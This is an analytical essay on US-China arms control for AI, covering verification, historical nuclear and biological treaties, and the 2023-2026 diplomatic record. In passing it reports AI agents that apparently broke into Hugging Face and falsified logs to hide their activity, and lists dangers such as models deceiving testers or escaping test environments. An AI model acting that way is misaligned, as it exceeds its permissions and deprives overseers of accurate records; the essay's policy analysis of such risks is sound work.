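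The usual remedy is to build equipment that reveals only whether a country has complied. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong points out that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without exposing a model or its training data. According to War on the Rocks, no one has proven that monitoring of frontier AI could protect secrets this well against a hostile state.

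Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia because they suspected that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. A feature that American officials regard as verification may look like sabotage to Chinese officials, so the two countries would probably have to design it together. American and Chinese researchers have at least begun to discuss the subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), for instance, stresses that verification methods vary in maturity and need further testing.

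### Smaller agreements

Rivals can also cooperate without limiting AI. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* classifies it as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that makes accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The channel has no inspections or penalties and does not change who is ahead.

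Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to help it and were not joining the war. A government whose AI agents had broken into a foreign network might need to send a similar message. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

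In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose modest talks in which the two governments would exchange technical methods for dealing with cyberattacks, misuse and unreliable systems, but would not discuss export controls. They also recommend sending senior officials and technical experts together.

States that distrust each other can reach agreements more easily if they define dangers the same way. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao describes Chinese safety guidance that lists dangers such as models improving themselves, deceiving their testers or breaking out of test environments. American companies worry about the same dangers. The two countries could agree on definitions without agreeing on laws, which would make incident reports easier to understand.

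Sharing safety research is more delicate, because some of it also makes models more capable or reveals how to attack them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines areas of research separately. There is a precedent from 1962, when an American official publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The locks made a Soviet accident less likely and did not help the Soviet Union win a war. A method for keeping AI agents within their instructions might also reduce the risk of accidents without helping a rival win a war, though more reliable agents would be more useful to an army.

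States can easily announce agreements on narrow uses of AI, but compliance is hard to check. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how their understanding would work. An inspector could confirm that a drone needs human approval before firing, but its owner could change the software the next day. The governments may still keep the promise in peacetime, because no government wants a machine to start a war by itself. It would be harder to keep during a war, when an enemy might jam the link between a drone and its operator.

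### Four treaties

In 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented his country's plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous atomic activity, inspect any country, and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls worked out afterwards. Each order suited the side that proposed it, and neither had a stage at which both sides would have felt safe.

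The Baruch Plan also ran into the power shift problem. After giving up their bombs, the Americans would still have known how to build them, while the Soviets would have had to stop learning how. Inspectors would also have exposed much else that the Soviet Union kept secret. Stalin already had a bomb project and might have refused any plan. The Americans did little to reassure the Soviets, and carried out two nuclear tests in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

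By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had large nuclear arsenals, and people around the world were worried about fallout from nuclear tests. Instruments outside a country could detect tests in the air but could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Each government chose its number based on how much doubt it could accept, not on a scientific calculation, and the Soviets saw inspections as a chance to spy.

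The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect from a distance, and it left underground tests alone. It greatly reduced fallout but didn't stop the arms race, because the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for decades. An AI treaty designed the same way would limit huge training runs but not smaller ones. That would help only if the danger came mainly from the huge ones.

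The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. Richard Nixon had already renounced them for the United States in 1969, which looked like the kind of signal Kydd recommends. But the Soviet government suspected a trick, and after signing the treaty it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Moscow blamed on bad meat. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

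Inspections would have been difficult because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs, and vaccine companies have trade secrets to protect. According to War on the Rocks, later efforts to agree on inspections also failed because of ordinary disputes over business secrets, defensive research and export controls. AI software is similarly hard to inspect, though the data centres it runs on are easier to see. Pasechnik's defection supports the case for whistleblowers, but it came some 15 years after the cheating began, and an AI agreement probably could not wait that long.

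The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had the strongest checks of the four. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 ground-launched missiles, and each country's inspectors lived outside the other's missile factories. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts developed equipment to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the similar-looking but permitted SS-25 by the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors could identify a missile from this one measurement without opening it, but no equally simple measurement can show whether an AI model is dangerous.

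The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the Americans of violations too. The United States left the treaty in 2019, partly because China had never been bound by it and had built many missiles of the same range. American intelligence had detected the cheating, but by then Russia wanted the missile more than the treaty. For about two decades, though, the treaty had kept a class of missiles out of Europe.

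### Progress that inspectors cannot see

A limit on chips may not stop people from finding ways to train better models with fewer chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the ideas behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those ideas with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, an amount too small to detect in practice.

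If better methods cut the chips needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 after three years, and satellites would no longer find it. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it affected many ordinary companies.

Scher's answer is to restrict some research as well. He lists 28 possible checks, including rewards for whistleblowers, automated review of computer code, and auditors who work full-time inside laboratories, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so developers would still need big, visible experiments. He guesses that a legal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If AI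 systems do most of the research, copies of them could work with no human researchers present to report it. These answers strongly support the view that an agreement could delay AI development for years, but offer little evidence that it could last indefinitely.

### A sudden dash for the lead

Cheating is most tempting when a short lead could be decisive. Suppose a government would gain nine times as much from cheating successfully as it would lose by being caught. Cheating would then leave it worse off on average only if the chance of being caught were above 90 per cent.

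Several imperfect checks could together reach that level. If Baker and colleagues' six methods each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation and were fully independent, at least one would catch it 95 per cent of the time. But if a government could frighten its employees into silence, neither whistleblowing nor interviews would work. The other four methods would catch a violation only 87 per cent of the time, which would make cheating worthwhile again.

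The other states also need time to respond to a violation. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave them time by limiting Iran's uranium and centrifuges, so that Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for a bomb instead of two or three months. An AI agreement could similarly require countries to switch off chips or move them to shared sites. If a government broke the agreement and its rival found out after two months, the rival could restart its own work and would be about two months behind. If a two-month lead were decisive, no known inspection system would be good enough. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen to a violator besides its rival restarting work, and the end of the INF Treaty shows why that question matters.

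### Who gives up more

The leading country may not want to stop while it is winning. It might agree to a limit if it doubted that its lead would last, feared losing control of its own AI, or thought the follower might attack. It might also accept a weaker agreement, such as one discussed in War on the Rocks, under which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Both could continue to develop AI, but neither could surprise the other as easily, so a leading country that was counting on surprise would still refuse.

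The follower fears the opposite, that an agreement will make its inferiority permanent. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of about three battleships for every five American ones, but at the end of 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A follower is more likely to stay if it gets something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that verification could let the United States replace some bans on selling chips with checks on how buyers use them. China would then gain computing power for civilian work, and Washington would learn more about what Chinese companies do with it. This would satisfy Americans who fear particular military uses, but not those who think any growth in Chinese AI is dangerous.

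### Talks as a way to stall

A government can also negotiate to gain time. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961 after a pause of almost three years, while its diplomats were still discussing a test ban in Geneva. It must have been preparing the tests for months, and the Americans, who had also paused, were less ready to resume.

But governments can negotiate without stopping work first. The Americans had paused before they had a treaty they could check, and a government can avoid that mistake by continuing its programme until inspections begin. It can also ask for an early step that is hard to fake, such as a list of large data centres that it can check by satellite. A rival that is stalling will probably keep finding reasons to delay. An honest one may hesitate too, because the list would help an enemy choose targets, so the two sides would do better to exchange lists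 on the same day.

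## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Since 2023 the United States and China have reached several agreements about AI, although neither has given up its hostile image of the other. Most are promises to talk, and anyone can check whether the talks happen. Promises that would restrain their armed forces are much harder to check, and the latest one does not seem to exist in writing.

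| Meeting | What the two sides promised | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI | Anyone |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody outside each country's own nuclear command |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a new dialogue | Anyone |
| Washington, September 2026 | To meet again in November and set up a channel for AI incidents | Anyone can see whether they meet, but only the two governments know whether the channel works |
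| Shenzhen, November 2026 | According to American officials, to keep humans involved in major military decisions and agree on "joint guardrails" | Nobody, because neither side has published any terms |

### Talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi met in November 2023 at Woodside, south of San Francisco. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the leaders told their diplomats to start work. The two countries took almost three years to agree on such a line.

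American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, was one of the two leaders of the American side. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

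Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Chinese government as treating the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. The Americans wanted a specialised discussion of risk. Diplomats responsible for the relationship would naturally raise its biggest dispute, which was over chips. An American who already distrusted China could overlook this more ordinary explanation and conclude that Chinese officials cared only about chips.

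American officials still disagree about what the Chinese believed. Sullivan thinks they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so losing control of it seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that they were as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its dangers as they claimed. He points out that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely and complain about their shortage of computing power. Clearer evidence of danger could make China more willing to cooperate if Sullivan is right. Remler's view implies that the Chinese officials already understood the danger and were bargaining, but his evidence is about engineers, and diplomats may have known much less.

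In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still identify an incoming missile and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to act would still make the decision, but might have little choice except to believe the AI's warning. The agreement is therefore much narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how people sometimes describe it.

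The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so the Lima statement gave the United States no new duty. It mattered because China agreed to it. Neither side could inspect the other's nuclear command, but the promise did not require much trust because neither leader would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him.

Sullivan called Lima "a breaking of the seal" and urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but found them uninterested. The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it remarkable that the two countries then went more than two years without official talks on AI.

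### How Mythos changed minds in Washington

In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. People in government and industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and health services. In May the Los Angeles Times reported that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing. Sullivan said the Trump administration's attitude had changed within a few weeks.

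The two governments were probably alarmed for different reasons. Americans could see that criminals or a rival might soon have a similar model, while Chinese officials knew that an American company already had one. Remler said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

Mythos did not lead Washington to negotiate limits on AI. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said at the time that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything. A model like Mythos could strengthen that belief. In April the White House had also accused Chinese actors of copying American models through distillation on an industrial scale, but did not accuse Beijing of approving this. Some officials did now want a way to reach Beijing in an emergency. Mythos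 was not necessarily the only cause of this interest, since the White House may also have wanted something to announce at the summit.

In Beijing that May, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They signed nothing, and four months later the American chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China had still not shipped, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

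By September the two governments had almost reversed their positions. In Geneva, the Americans had raised the dangers of advanced AI and the Chinese had shown little interest. Now the Chinese were worried that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in ThePrint. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them.

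Mythos and OpenAI's runaway agents may have convinced Chinese officials that the danger was real. But limits on the most advanced models would mostly restrict the country that had them. Americans could therefore suspect a trap, for the same reason that Sullivan says the Chinese suspected one in 2024. The Los Angeles Times notes that Washington came to regret earlier agreements on trade and hacking that it thought had put American companies at a disadvantage.

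### The September dialogue and the incident channel

The first AI talks of Trump's second term took place in New York in September, during a round of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Expectations were low. The Washington Examiner reported that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Reuters the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

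Bessent and He are more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, and both can take a problem directly to their presidents. But they also negotiate tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute could hold up the safety talks, or one side could offer cooperation on safety in exchange for chips. MacCarthy and Schonander say the questions the governments need to settle include how the talks relate to chip controls, what to do about open-source models, and China's access to American models.

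Xi's state visit followed a few days later. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News.

China and the United States gave the dialogue different purposes. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said it would help AI benefit people widely and help build a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". He also said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, as Xinhua's Japanese service reported. Bessent described a narrower purpose in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).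 He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would also compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping humans in charge.

Bessent warned in the same speech against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad. An American official might see no contradiction between the rule and the dialogue, because the dialogue was meant to make competition safer. A Chinese official who thought the talks were meant to put the relationship on an equal footing could reasonably see the rule as a step backwards.

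The governments also have not said publicly what the incident channel is for. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" could be a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

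Experts interviewed by VOA described what a working channel would require. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

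The July attack on Hugging Face shows why company reporting matters, because OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing until OpenAI worked out what had happened. VOA reports that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so even an honest American explanation might have been based on bad evidence. A suspicious Chinese official would want details his own engineers could check, such as which computers the attack came from.

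### What each side says happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. In the same interview, reported by The Straits Times, he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An air defence system that shoots down a missile by itself would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

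The Chinese account is more general and does not mention military decisions. According to Global Times (2026), which relied on Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. No written statement released after the talks mentioned military decisions either, according to VOA.

Bessent may have made a general remark by Xi sound more definite, or Xi may have agreed privately without wanting to bind his armed forces in public. In either case, if China later fielded a weapon that chose its own targets, Americans might accuse it of breaking a promise it had never acknowledged making. The leaders did put something else in writing when they and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

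Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agrees with the aim but wants clear limits. He told VOA that China's armed forces hope to use AI to act faster than their enemies, and that commanders under pressure could start relying on whatever a machine recommends. An officer who approves a hundred recommendations an hour without examining them has very little control over the decisions, despite being involved in all of them. Udinmwen notes that the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

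On 20 November, Trump said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The remark was a change of tone, as he had spent months rejecting guardrails. WGCU links it to a series of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director.

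But Trump had also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and on 20 November he repeated his claim that whoever wins AI wins. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent would probably agree, though he would consider this approach prudent, while many Chinese officials would consider it unequal.

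### Whether the November round took place

In September the two governments promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that they had confirmed it for 27 November and were discussing the agenda and who would attend. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the meeting took place, so they may have held it quietly or postponed it. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is operating. VOA noted that Bessent did not say in his speech on 10 November.

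The trade talks moved faster. Officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss farm trade, and China's Commerce Ministry described the talks the next day (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). Farm trade is easier to negotiate because both governments know what a soybean purchase is and can count it. George Chen, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, thinks starting with something easy could also build trust. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they would have another chance to say what the guardrails are.

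### A base to build on, or close to the limit

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the dangers, according to VOA.

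Sisson does not expect breakthroughs either, but thinks even a modest agreement could become a foundation for more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Samm Sacks of New America told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. All of them expect small results for now, but they differ over whether these are likely to lead to bigger ones.

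The record so far supports both hope and doubt about talks between the two countries. The Geneva talks went badly, yet Biden and Xi reached the Lima agreement six months later, which suggests that disappointing talks can still lead to agreement. The channel then collapsed when the American government changed. In November 2026 Trump and Xi met three days after the new chip rule and during a spying scandal at Nvidia, so their personal diplomacy can evidently survive serious disputes. But an arrangement that depends on Trump, Xi and Bessent could disappear as quickly as the one that depended on Biden's officials.

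Changes in the American lead could also affect the talks. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump can approve the talks more easily because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, a successful Chinese model could make Washington less willing to talk, even if it made Beijing more confident. McGuire's argument implies that a wider American lead might help because China would have less hope of catching up, although China might also have more to fear.

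Chinese scholars mostly want modest steps too. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She suggests exchanges on how to test AI for safety, common terms for its risks and exercises in which officials work through hypothetical incidents. Liao, a critic of China's armed forces, similarly complains about the lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Such exercises could expose gaps in the incident channel before an emergency, without requiring either side to reveal an AI model.

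The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, has also proposed shared terms for AI risks. These would help because the usual Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security". An American who proposes talks on AI safety may mean preventing accidents, while a Chinese listener may think of American restrictions or hidden controls in Nvidia's chips. But a hostile government could accept shared definitions as easily as a friendly one, so agreeing on them would be weak evidence of its intentions.

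Unofficial talks have already made some progress. Brookings and Tsinghua University began discussions on AI and national security in 2019, and participants have worked on a glossary. In March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

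The scientists could agree more easily than officials because they were not negotiating over chips and could not commit their governments. They had also chosen to attend a meeting about AI safety, so their agreement is weak evidence of what generals or trade officials think. But the red lines describe events that a government could recognise and report. An AI that copied itself onto computers in the other country without permission would be a reasonable first entry on a list of incidents that justify a call.
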